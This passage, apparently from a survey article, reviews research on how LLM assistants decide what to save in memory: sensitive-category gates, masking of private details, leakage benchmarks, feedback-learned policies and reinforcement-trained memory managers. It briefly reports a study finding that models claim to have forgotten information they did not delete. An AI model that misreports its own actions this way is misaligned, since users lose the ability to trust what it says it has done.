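For example, FENCE would label Maya's April message as health and keep the whole chat out of memory, including her request for gym exercises. The memory manager would also have no record that she had dropped the race, so the old note about the half marathon would stay in memory and be wrong.

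One participant thought it "not ideal" to exclude a whole conversation that might hold months or years of unrelated material, and another suggested removing only the identifying details. A third pointed out that the label "personal identifying" could lead people to think only of their own information. Xu and colleagues chose to exclude whole conversations because this gives users a clear boundary, but they accept that recognising a sensitive category and deciding what to do about it are separate.

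The 15 participants tried both FENCE and a conventional system that let them inspect and delete memories afterwards. The table gives their median ratings.

| Measure | Conventional system | FENCE | Participants who rated FENCE higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usability** | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| **Trust** | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| **Understanding of what it saves and why** | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
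| **Mental effort (lower is better)** | 4 | 3 | 2 of 15 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the drop in effort was not. Participants had less to clean up but had to set up the categories and decide when to make exceptions. All of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Their sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short for anyone to miss a memory that the gate had blocked. The study compared FENCE with cleaning up afterwards, not with a model good at judging what to leave out.

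### How accurate are the labels?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether language models can apply the categories as people do. They put together 1,300 messages. Each category had 70, of which 50 were invented and 20 came from real chat logs, and the other 250 messages contained nothing sensitive. Three researchers decided whether each message belonged in each category, which made 19,500 yes-or-no decisions. All three agreed on 93.2% of these, and they settled the rest by majority vote.

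About one decision in ten was a yes, so a classifier that always answered no would be right about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of true yeses the model labels yes) and specificity (the share of true noes it labels no). Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. The last column of the table is estimated from the other published figures.

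| Model | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy where researchers disagreed | Precision in the test | Precision if one decision in 50 is a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | .796 | .838 | .635 | .439 | .12 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | .817 | .886 | .700 | .682 | .27 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | .944 | .944 | .660 | .664 | .26 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | .931 | .935 | .664 | .644 | .24 |

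Where the researchers disagreed, all four models scored only moderately better than the .5 expected from guessing. The researchers were least consistent about traumatic events. For instance, they could not agree on whether a severe workplace injury counted as one. A better model would not solve this, because there is no agreed answer for it to match. The labels also record only whether a message belongs in a category, not whether anyone would want the assistant to forget it.

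Precision depends heavily on how common sensitive messages are. If r is the recall, s the specificity and π the share of decisions that should be a yes, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a recall and a balanced accuracy of .944, so its specificity must also be .944. Out of 1,000 decisions in the test, about 105 should be a yes. The model correctly flags 99 of these and wrongly flags 50 of the other 895, so its precision is 99 out of 149, or .66.

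In everyday use, any one category is likely to be rarer than that. If 20 decisions in 1,000 should be yes, the model correctly flags 19 of them and wrongly flags 55 of the other 980. Only 19 of its 74 flags (.26) are correct, even though the model is no worse than before.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the assistant does with a flagged fact. With the illustrative values used earlier, an assistant that cannot ask should drop a fact if the user is more than 20% likely to object to saving it. A precision of .26 is just above that threshold, but it equals the chance of an objection only if the user would object to every correctly flagged fact. If she would welcome a quarter of them, the chance falls to about 0.19, and blocking everything flagged does more harm than good.

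FENCE's errors also add up, because one flagged message keeps the whole conversation out of memory. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 50 and its errors are independent. A chat of 20 harmless messages then has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of being excluded. Some false alarms don't matter, though. If a message about a break-up also gets a mistaken health label, a user who protects both categories loses nothing extra.

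Xu and colleagues defend FENCE's caution because users can add back a fact it left out, whereas an unwanted memory is harder to undo. Several participants agreed, at least for categories they had chosen themselves. This works for people who read the banner, but others may notice only that their assistant has forgotten things.

### Masking private details

SP-Mem, the research system that asks before it uses a private detail, keeps much more than FENCE does. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, describe how it handles a message:

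1. A language model turns the message into short facts and into links between a person and an attribute.
2. Rules pick out private values of 37 types, such as email addresses, diagnoses and bank accounts.
3. The system replaces each private value with a vaguer one. It keeps the last four digits of a phone number, for example, and turns a credit score of 785 into "very good credit" and a penicillin allergy into a medication allergy.
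4. The vague version goes into the memory that the assistant normally searches. The exact value goes into a separate protected store, and a key links the two.
5. When the user later asks for something, a model works out whether the task needs an exact value. If it does, the assistant asks permission. If the user refuses, it has to manage with the vague version.

The researchers tested this on 100 invented users with 2,100 past dialogues and 5,400 new requests. The system found private values with a recall of .992 and a precision of .965. It asked for permission in 84% to 92% of cases where the task needed an exact value, depending on the model, and never asked when the task didn't need one.

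When the user refused permission, exact private values still appeared in about 1.2% of answers. When a task needed only the user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of answers, compared with 16% for a model that had the full history. These figures count only exact values, so an answer that revealed a user's "sleep issue" instead of "primary insomnia" would not count as exposure.

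SP-Mem's detection rates are much higher than those of FENCE's models, but its task was far easier. Wang and colleagues generated the private values themselves, many in a fixed format, such as a 16-digit card number. FENCE's models had to decide whether a message, sometimes a real one, revealed shame or a risky friendship. Still, a classifier is well suited to detecting values with a fixed format. SP-Mem's published rates imply that it wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless items, so its precision would be roughly .85 even if only one item in 50 were private.

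Masking is a poor solution for someone who never wanted the assistant to keep the information, because the exact diagnosis stays in the protected store. It can also remove necessary details. "Medication allergy" is of little use, and could be dangerous, if the user has refused permission and the assistant no longer has the name of the drug. Any list of private types also has gaps. Wang and colleagues class a person's usual reaction to stress as an ordinary preference, so SP-Mem stores it unmasked, though it is similar to the emotional disclosures that people told Xu's team they wanted forgotten.

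### How good is the model's judgment?

Most evidence about model judgment concerns what models reveal, not what they save. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) had models write messages, for instance to a landlord or a loan officer, on behalf of ten invented people with about 147 memories each. For each task, GPT-5 had labelled the memories as necessary or inappropriate to share. It labelled them from the perspectives of three kinds of people, ranging from one who distrusts organisations to one who is unconcerned about privacy, and the study used only the labels on which all three agreed.

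Each model wrote every message five times. A memory counted as a violation if it appeared even once where it should not have. Completeness is the average share of necessary memories that the messages included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| **GPT-5** | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 46.4% | 52.8% |
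| **Qwen-3 32B** | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These are worst-case figures. With one attempt at each message, GPT-5's violations were 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Rare slips add up over many occasions. If a model reveals a fact with probability p on each occasion, the chance that it does so at least once in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance becomes 33% over 40 occasions. GPT-5's judgment was also unstable, since it leaked different facts when given the same prompt again.

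The models usually identified the relevant subject but chose poorly among the details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14% of those it did not need. One model's message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. When instructed to be more careful, GPT-5 left out necessary facts along with the inappropriate ones.

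These are 2025 models, and training can improve this kind of judgment. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that cut a small model's violations on the same test from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. A company therefore has to retest the model's judgment after each round of training, just as it would retest a classifier.

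The results provide little direct evidence about how models decide what to write to memory. The models received ready-made memories and knew both the task and the recipient. An assistant deciding what to save knows neither, which should make the choice harder. But saving is also easier in one way, because the model can leave a fact out of memory without spoiling the message it is writing. The violation rates therefore don't measure how often models save facts they shouldn't. In tests with AdaMem, which do examine writing, models were weak at rejecting distractors.

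### Secrets that no single message contains

Model judgment should have its clearest advantage where harmless facts combine into a sensitive one. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the code used to book it, and in a third they come across a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

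The researchers' benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases like this. They checked that each secret could be inferred from the full history but not from any single session. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order, and Qwen3.5-9B answered an everyday request three times using what each had stored. It stated the complete secret in at least two of the three answers in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. With the full transcripts, it did so in 22.9% of cases. LangMem had the lowest rate, but it had kept all the necessary details in only about 60% of trials, so it may have protected some secrets by losing part of them.

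A classifier that reads one message at a time cannot catch these secrets, because no single message contains a whole one. A memory manager that uses its own judgment could, but only if it compares each new fact with everything stored. Mem0 looks up only the most similar memories, and a date doesn't resemble a booking code. The manager also can't detect the danger until the last piece arrives. None of the six systems was designed to look for such combinations, so the test does not show that a model would fail if a developer told it to look for them.

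Yang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two of the systems, A-Mem and MemGPT:

| Remedy | Secrets stated, A-Mem | Secrets stated, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20% | 18% |
| **Instruction to protect privacy** | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 21% |
| **Masking personal values** | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| **Second model checks the answer** | 0% | 0.3% | 28% | 28% |

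Masking works much as it does in SP-Mem, and here it removed details that the tasks needed. Task completion was low throughout, partly because some tasks required answers to omit unrelated personal information. That requirement is also why the second model raised completion. Checking the finished answer did best because the combination was visible by then and the checker also had information about what the task permitted. For secrets of this kind, a good write policy probably can't replace a check at the time of use.

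### Combining the two

FENCE's classifiers are themselves language models, so the choice is between asking a model a fixed question and asking it an open one. People mostly agree on whether a message reveals something about health, so researchers can test a model's answers to that question. Whether to remember the message is a more open question because it depends on what the user wants and what will happen later.

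An assistant can replace part of the open question with several fixed ones. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) does this for memories the assistant is about to use. A model labels each memory by its kind, whom it concerns, how certain it is and how long it applies, and a fixed policy then determines whether the assistant may use it. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar before saving, assessing each candidate memory on several interpretable criteria.

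For sensitive facts, the model might be asked whether the fact is about the user, whether it is fictional, whether the user stated it, and whether she asked the assistant to save it. The answers would distinguish facts about a novelist's heroine from facts about the novelist, and facts about Maya's friend from facts about Maya, which a topic label can't do. The model could still answer any of these questions wrongly, but developers could measure how often it does.

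Researchers don't know how well such combinations work with real users. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 180 sources published up to November 2026 and found that the direct evidence on protecting persistent memory comes from controlled tests. A fair comparison would give the same real conversations to a classifier, a model with open instructions and a combination of the two, then ask the users which notes they wanted.

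For now, the simplest combination is a short list of hard limits, with model judgment for everything else. Passport and card numbers suit a hard limit because, unlike most sensitive facts, they have a recognisable form. The limit would also hold when pasted text tells the model to save the number. Anthropic's ban on saving immigration status is harder to enforce this way, since people can reveal their status without using any particular word or number.

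A developer could also reverse the order, so that the model proposes notes and a classifier checks them. If the model proposes 20% of the facts that a user would not want saved, and the classifier misses 5.6% of those, about 1% of the unwelcome facts would reach memory. This estimate assumes the two make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models and the same ambiguous remarks confuse them.

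Using two filters also loses more of the facts the user wants kept. If each filter lets through 94% of them, only about 88% get through both. The classifier would need the original conversation as well as the note, because a note about a bereavement may not show that it happened to a character in a novel.

For broad categories such as health, it makes more sense for the classifier to flag messages and the model to review them. In the earlier calculation, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 74 decisions in 1,000, and 55 of those flags were wrong. If the assistant asked the user about all 74, she would soon approve them by reflex. But suppose the model read each flagged message in context and dismissed 45 of the 55 false alarms, but also mistakenly dismissed one of the 19 correct flags. The user would then get 28 questions, 18 of them about something sensitive.

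A user's own instructions should override the flag, so that someone who asks her assistant to remember an allergy does not have to confirm it. The second look does not help with facts the classifier never flags. A classifier using Xu's categories would flag debt or a secret job search, but one using a list based on Article 9 would not, leaving the model's judgment as the only safeguard when the assistant decides what to save.

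## Can a model follow a memory policy learned from a user's feedback?

Users disagree about what is worth remembering, so an assistant could learn from its own user's corrections instead of relying on a fixed list or a general sense of what matters. AdaMem, which Chen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, turns those corrections into a written policy that a model reads whenever it saves something. When users stated their wishes, AdaMem usually learned the right policy, but it still saved about four-fifths of the distractors.

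### From a correction to a rule

A conventional extractor, M = E(C), applies the same standard to everyone. AdaMem gives it a second input besides the conversation C, a policy P in ordinary language:

M = E(C, P)

From time to time, an updater U reads the current policy together with the interaction history H and revises it:

P′ = U(P, H)

The extractor then uses P′ for the next batch. The model's weights stay the same, and only the text of the policy changes.

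Suppose Maya is producing a brochure for Priya, a project manager, and often asks her assistant for help with it. The assistant has been saving everything Priya thinks about the design, and Maya tells it, "I only need Priya's deadlines. Her opinions change every day." The next week, Maya mentions that Priya now hates the blue cover and has moved the printing deadline to 14 June. The table shows how the correction should change what the assistant saves.

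| | Policy for Priya | What the assistant should save |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the correction** | Save Priya's decisions and opinions about the project. | The deadline is 14 June. Priya dislikes the blue cover. |
| **After the correction** | Save the deadlines Priya sets. Leave out her opinions about the design. | The deadline is 14 June. |

The new rule applies only to Priya. If Maya's sister comments on the same cover, a different policy determines whether the assistant keeps the comment. An updater can also overgeneralize from a correction. If it shortened the policy to "save only deadlines", the assistant might not record that Priya had left the company.

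### Ten weeks, six people

To test the system, Chen and colleagues built AdaMem-Bench, a set of five invented stories that each cover ten weeks. In each story the user deals with six people and wants the assistant to remember different things about each, so a remark worth keeping from one person may be a distractor from another. The researchers labelled the facts to keep and the distractors, and wrote 100 questions per story. In one version of the test, the feedback states what the user wants remembered, while in the other the updater has to infer the preference from implicit feedback.

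On average, across two extraction models and both kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, and stored 9.27% fewer items. Accuracy had been 96.2% with a store containing only the right facts, so AdaMem closed about a quarter of the gap between Mem0 and that score.

AdaMem's smaller store is a more dependable benefit than its improvement in accuracy. When the researchers ran one version of the test on 20 new stories, the accuracy gain shrank to 1.45 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 3.25), and AdaMem beat Mem0 in only 12 of the 20. When they mixed in routine requests unrelated to the user's life, AdaMem stored 14% to 19% fewer items than Mem0 at every level of traffic, while the difference in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.2 points.

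AdaMem's effect on retrieval was mixed too. With explicit feedback and a DeepSeek model as the extractor, the evidence needed for an answer was among the first five retrieved items for 64.6% of questions with AdaMem, compared with 54.2% with Mem0. But the share of those items that concerned the wrong person was also higher with AdaMem, at 35.2% compared with 31.1%.

All the stories are synthetic and use six recurring kinds of preference. Language models judged most of the results, and a judge from another model family agreed with the original judge on 98.45% of answers, so the choice of judge probably matters little. The results are less certain to hold for real users, who may express their preferences badly, change them or never mention them.

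### Learning the rule and applying it

The researchers also compared each learned policy with the preference they had written for that person. By week ten, the policies matched in 95.0% of cases with explicit feedback and 63.3% with implicit feedback. An assistant therefore learns what to remember much more accurately when the user states it than when the assistant has to infer it from the user's behaviour.

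Even with a correct policy, the extractor saved most of the distractors. Under explicit feedback, AdaMem kept 93.6% of the wanted facts but rejected only 20.1% of the distractors. Given 100 of each, it would save about 94 of the wanted facts and 80 of the distractors, so nearly half of its notes would be unwanted. Its balanced accuracy is 57%, not far above the 50% expected from saving facts at random.

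This is a problem for the answers and also for users who check the policy. If Maya opened the policy and read "leave out her opinions about the design", she would reasonably assume that the assistant was doing so. She would have to read the memories themselves to find out that it wasn't.

### Why might a model break a rule it has learned?

Chen and colleagues directly tested one explanation, that the updater had misunderstood the user. The 95.0% match largely rules this out for explicit feedback, but misunderstanding probably adds to the problem when feedback is implicit. The evidence on the other possible explanations comes from research on different tasks.

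One possibility is that the rest of the extractor's instructions favour saving and outweigh a line about ignoring Priya's opinions. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical memory prompt that lists seven types of information to remember, the last of them "miscellaneous". The model may return nothing if it finds nothing worth remembering, but the prompt has no list of things to leave out. In one of its examples, the user is looking for a restaurant in San Francisco, and the correct output is a memory of that.

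Developers also have a reason to write prompts this way. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared several extraction methods and concluded that less selective extraction better preserves the context needed for later answers. A test that measures only how well an assistant answers questions gives little credit for leaving things out, so tuning a system on such tests tends to make it save more.

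Models may also follow prohibitions less reliably than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) has detailed data on four models. In three of them, compliance with rules about what to include held up in long conversations, while compliance with rules about what to avoid declined. Length may matter less for an extractor, which works through a conversation in batches. The 2026 experiments in *Semantic Gravity Wells* are closer to AdaMem's result. They suggest that a model can understand a negative instruction and still fail to follow it.

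Compliance also depends on aspects of wording other than negation. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 100 tasks with the same required word counts and changed only the phrasing of the requirement. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other numbers, but only 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". They complied 50.1% of the time with the equally negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words". In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%.

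Counting words is very different from choosing memories, but the result is a reason to test a policy's wording as well as its meaning. For example, "Save only the deadlines Priya sets" may or may not work better than a list of exclusions. AdaMem's alignment score can't show which works better, because it measures whether a policy has the right meaning, and two policies with the same meaning may produce different results.

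Finally, some distractors may be hard to separate from the wanted facts. If Maya writes that Priya moved the deadline because she hates the cover, a model could keep the opinion as the reason for the new date. But this kind of mistake is unlikely to account for four-fifths of the distractors.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the extractor the correct policy from the start, in several wordings, with and without the general list of things to save. They could then show the model each note it had written and ask whether the note fits the policy. If the model recognised its own violations, it would have understood the rule but not applied it while writing.

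### Other tests of selective memory

Models can avoid saving too much. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared two instructions for writing memories when space was short. One simply asked the model to summarise the session, and the other asked it to keep whatever was needed to work out the answer again. As the limit tightened, the share of cases in which a reader could recover the right answer fell from 46% to zero with the summary request, because the summaries kept eye-catching distractors and dropped the dull rule that determined the answer. With the other instruction, the share stayed between 56% and 82%. A one-sentence instruction can therefore greatly change what a model writes, at least when it says what to keep and limited space forces the model to choose.

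Other systems err in the opposite direction. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 20 invented users who need memory for different activities. One plans a honeymoon over many sessions, while another asks only occasional travel questions. The researchers put a gate in front of the memory system to decide, after each session, whether that session belonged to a long project or was a one-off. The gate received no information about what the user wanted, so it had to infer the policy as well as apply it.

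| What the gate could see | Model | Sessions worth storing that it missed | One-off sessions that it stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The current session** | Qwen3 14B | 45.7% | 11.7% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 30.1% | 25.9% |
| **Summaries of recent sessions as well** | Qwen3 14B | 71.5% | 0.8% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 28.7% | 21.1% |
| **A running note of the user's projects** | Qwen3 14B | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 1.8% | 65.2% |

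GPT-5 mini with the running note made much the same mistake as AdaMem, keeping most of what it should have skipped along with nearly everything useful. Qwen3 with recent summaries instead discarded most of the sessions that mattered. The balance between these errors depends on the model and the context it is given, so a developer who fixes one may cause the other.

The running note also failed when users' needs changed. Once a long project ended and the user asked only one-off questions on the subject, the gate kept storing those sessions as part of the old project. A policy learned from feedback could go out of date in the same way. After Priya's project ends, Maya has little reason to tell her assistant that the deadlines no longer matter.

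Memory systems do badly even at following a request to forget something, which is about the simplest policy a user can give. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests into long invented conversations. Some requests covered a single fact, and others covered a period of time or a whole category, such as everything medical. They also ran each conversation without the requests, so that a system could not pass just because it had never stored the fact. Across six memory systems and three language models, no combination fully handled more than two of the 135 requests.

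The test was strict, requiring a system to remove the information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts later and withstand five kinds of indirect questioning. But the failures were substantial, since the systems either left the information easy to extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

An assistant may also report success when it has failed. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that current models did not delete information on request, even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Removing the messages that match the request is not enough, because later messages often repeat or build on them. So if Maya's assistant replies "I'll stop saving Priya's opinions", that is poor evidence that the assistant will stop.

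### Written policies or trained weights?

A written policy is attractive mainly because a person can read and correct it. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a system that turns feedback into guideline files that people can inspect, debug and edit by hand. Maya could change the rule about Priya in a few seconds without affecting any other user, and a developer could give the same text to a newer model. A preference trained into a model's weights has none of these advantages, and training a separate model for every user would be expensive.

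A drawback of controlling memory through prompts is that the quality depends on how well the model follows instructions. AdaMem exposed this problem, and the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also notes it. Training by reward can instead make the desired behaviour habitual and produce strategies that nobody wrote down, but it requires substantial computing power.

Written policies also tend to grow. In *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), each failure can add a tip to the extraction prompt, such as an instruction to convert relative dates to calendar dates, and the prompts become more detailed over time. The system in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) limits this by grouping failures by type and combining the lessons into one prompt, with a preference for small edits over complete rewrites. A long policy may be harder for a model to follow,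 and fewer users will read it.

A more detailed policy can also fit its test instead of its user. In March 2026, three months before AdaMem, Cheng and colleagues tried revising a memory policy from feedback. A model rewrote the list of things to remember after each round, and over ten rounds a vague entry about skill levels became a rule about teaching approaches suited to different levels of experience. The memory score, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect memory, rose from 0.172 to 0.197, and failures to record a fact fell from 29.3% to 26.3%. But the revised policies had copied the names of the test's variables from the feedback, so some of the gain may not carry over to other conversations. Cheng and colleagues also scored only what the agent remembered, not what it should have omitted, so a longer list of things to save could only help.

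A bad edit can do lasting damage if nobody checks it. AdaMem accepts any edit in a valid format. *BetaMem* (2026), which concerns robots and other agents that act in a physical setting, first replays a proposed rule on episodes that the updater has not seen. It also keeps the earlier version so the change can be undone. In *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a shared collection of readable memory instructions after failures, and a small trained network chooses which of them to apply. The system restores an earlier collection if performance drops.

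A single user rarely provides enough feedback for tests like these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking edits is difficult when feedback is sparse and preferences change. Showing the user the edit would take less effort. Maya could quickly confirm that she wants Priya's deadlines but not her opinions, and she would notice if the assistant had turned this into a rule about everyone at work.

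Confirming the rule doesn't ensure that the extractor follows it, so a second check on each note seems worth adding. It could work like the gate that Wang and colleagues built into Jarvis, which judges every candidate fact separately. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a similar check, using Maya's policy, caught 80% of the unwanted notes and wrongly rejected 5% of the wanted ones. About 89 of AdaMem's 94 wanted notes and 16 of its 80 distractors would remain. The check would help less if it made the same mistakes as the extractor.

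AdaMem's preferences concern relevance, not privacy, so its 20.1% does not estimate how often a model would leave out a diagnosis when a user asked it to. Models might do better with sensitive facts, which are often easier to recognise than an irrelevant opinion about a brochure, but failures would also do much more harm. Until someone measures how well models follow such requests, a written policy is a good way to tell an assistant which project details matter, but a poor choice as the only protection for secrets. A rule that works outside the extractor is safer for secrets, such as the user-chosen categories that Xu and colleagues use to keep whole conversations out of memory.

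## How is the write decision trained to serve later answers?

Developers can train a memory manager's weights to improve its write decisions, instead of giving it a written policy. In most research on this, the manager writes notes and another model uses them to answer questions. When the answers are right, training makes the manager's choices more likely.

Small models can learn to write much more useful notes this way, but training also made their memory stores larger in two of the studies below.

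### Memory-R1

Yan and colleagues built Memory-R1 from two models. The memory manager receives a new fact x and the related memories M_old. It chooses an operation o (add, update, delete or do nothing) and writes the new text m′:

(o, m′) ~ π_θ(· | x, M_old)

Here π_θ is the manager with its current weights θ. The second model, the answer agent, later receives a question and 60 retrieved memories, picks out the relevant ones and answers.

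The manager is trained first, while the answer agent is kept fixed. The manager changes the memory store, the answer agent uses the changed store to answer a question, and the manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The answer agent is then trained with the same reward while the manager is kept fixed.

Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. Training the answer agent on another model's judgments, rather than exact matches, raised its judged accuracy from 57.5% to 63.6% but made its answers wordy. Asked whether two people had studied together, it replied with a sentence of explanation when "Yes" would have been enough.

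The questions come from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between invented people. The researchers used 152 questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. They describe this as a 1:1:8 split, so the training questions probably all concern one of the ten conversations. For each training example, GPT-4o-mini builds a starting memory store from a few dozen earlier turns, and the manager then processes a turn containing something a question asks about. Its training therefore includes many facts that later questions ask about, and probably far fewer that it should ignore.

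The table compares Memory-R1 with systems that rely on prompts alone, using two base models. "Overlap" is an F1 score for the words an answer shares with the reference, and "judged" is the share of answers that a language model marked as correct. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect.

| Method | LLaMA 8B, overlap | LLaMA 8B, judged | Qwen 7B, overlap | Qwen 7B, judged |
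|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval of raw dialogue** | 11.4 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| **Zep** | 22.6 | 42.8 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| **A-Mem** | 29.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 40.8 |
| **Mem0** | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| **Imitation of GPT-5** | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| **Memory-R1 with PPO** | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| **Memory-R1 with GRPO** | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Memory-R1, trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, beat Mem0 by 17 points on judged accuracy with LLaMA and by 8 with Qwen. A version trained only to imitate GPT-5 came within 4 points of the GRPO version with LLaMA and within half a point with Qwen. Training clearly helped, but the gain from using reinforcement learning instead of imitation was much smaller than the gain over Mem0.

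Training with GRPO also improved results on LongMemEval, a test built from chats between users and an assistant, without further training for that test. Judged accuracy rose from 44.2% to 55.4% for LLaMA and from 53.2% to 57.8% for Qwen. With PPO, Qwen's accuracy fell to 47.4%.

One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the limits of training. A speaker called Joanna says she would love two turtles but is allergic to them, and has just learned that she is allergic to cockroaches too. The untrained manager deleted three notes, including one that she finds turtles peaceful, and added a single note about her allergies. The trained manager kept her fondness for turtles, but its new note repeats the allergy and lists cockroaches among the reptiles. An exact-match reward penalises that kind of mistake only if it makes an answer wrong.

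### How GRPO learns from several attempts

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the manager try the same task several times and compares the results. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose Maya's store records that she doesn't eat meat, and she now mentions that fish is fine. If the assistant is later asked whether she eats fish, the right answer is "Yes".

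| Attempt | What the manager does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Updates the note to "does not eat meat but eats fish" | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| **B** | Adds "eats fish" and keeps the old note | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| **C** | Does nothing | No | 0 | −1 |
| **D** | Deletes the note about her diet | Not known | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for A and B and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for C and D. Training makes the manager more likely to do what it did in A and B, and less likely to do what it did in C and D.

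A rare success has a larger effect. If only A had succeeded, its advantage would be about +1.73, and the other three would each get about −0.58. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, the comparison would provide no training signal for the manager.

Memory-R1 adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ ρ_i A_i − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability when the manager made it. Increasing ρ_i raises the objective when A_i is positive and lowers it when A_i is negative. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the manager close to a reference version of itself. Some of the later systems drop this term to encourage exploration.

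GRPO does not distinguish between attempts that earn the same reward. Attempt A left one clear note and attempt B left two that might confuse a later answer, but both got the same advantage because both led to a correct answer to this question.

### One answer, many writes

In real use, an answer comes after many write decisions, some made long before. Suppose a manager makes 200 writes in Maya's chats between March and August, and a question about her diet depends on two of them. If the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives all 200 writes the same advantage. A wrong answer about her diet then makes a good note about her job less likely, even though the two are unrelated, and a right answer makes a careless note more likely.

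These errors can average out over enough attempts, but learning is slow and noisy. Later changes also make it harder to tell which write caused a wrong answer. If the manager saved Maya's diet correctly in March and overwrote it by mistake in June, the June write caused the wrong answer in August. Memory-R1 partly avoids this problem by starting each example from a ready-made store, so less happens between the write and the question.

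Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, train on longer sequences and add rewards for other signs of good writing. Their manager, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, keeps a short summary that is always in the prompt, a list of facts and a list of dated events. At step t it earns

r_t = r₁ + r₂,t + βr₃ + γr₄,t

The four parts measure different things:

- r₁ is the score on questions about the final memory.
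- r₂,t is the share of the manager's tool calls at that step that run without an error.
- r₃ is 1 minus the length of the memory divided by the length of the input, so shorter memories earn more.
- r₄,t is the share of writes at that step that a larger model judges to be valid for their part of the memory.

The tool-call and validity scores give the manager some feedback on each step, whereas all steps in an attempt share the same answer and length scores. The main comparison uses β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The researchers report that average performance fell by about 10 points without the validity score.

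Training used sequences of at most 30,000 tokens, but the manager also worked on inputs of up to 474,000. On MemoryAgentBench, a set of long tests of recall, classification and summarising, it averaged 0.592. This was a modest lead over simply retrieving two passages of the original text, which scored 0.532. A model that read only the last 32,000 tokens scored 0.480.

Little of the benchmark resembles ordinary personal memory. Only about 14% of Mem-α's training examples concern people's lives or their chats with an assistant. The rest are encyclopedia-style passages, labelled sentences and book chapters, which the manager has good reason to store in detail. Wang and colleagues also left out tests of conflicting information because they found the existing ones unrealistic.

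### Asking questions sooner

A more direct remedy is to test the memory after each conversation. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write five questions about every session in 50 long chat histories, 12,000 questions in all. During training, the manager makes eight attempts at each session, and another model answers the five questions from each resulting store. The reward is

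r = valid × (share of questions answered correctly) × (1 − 0.8ℓ)

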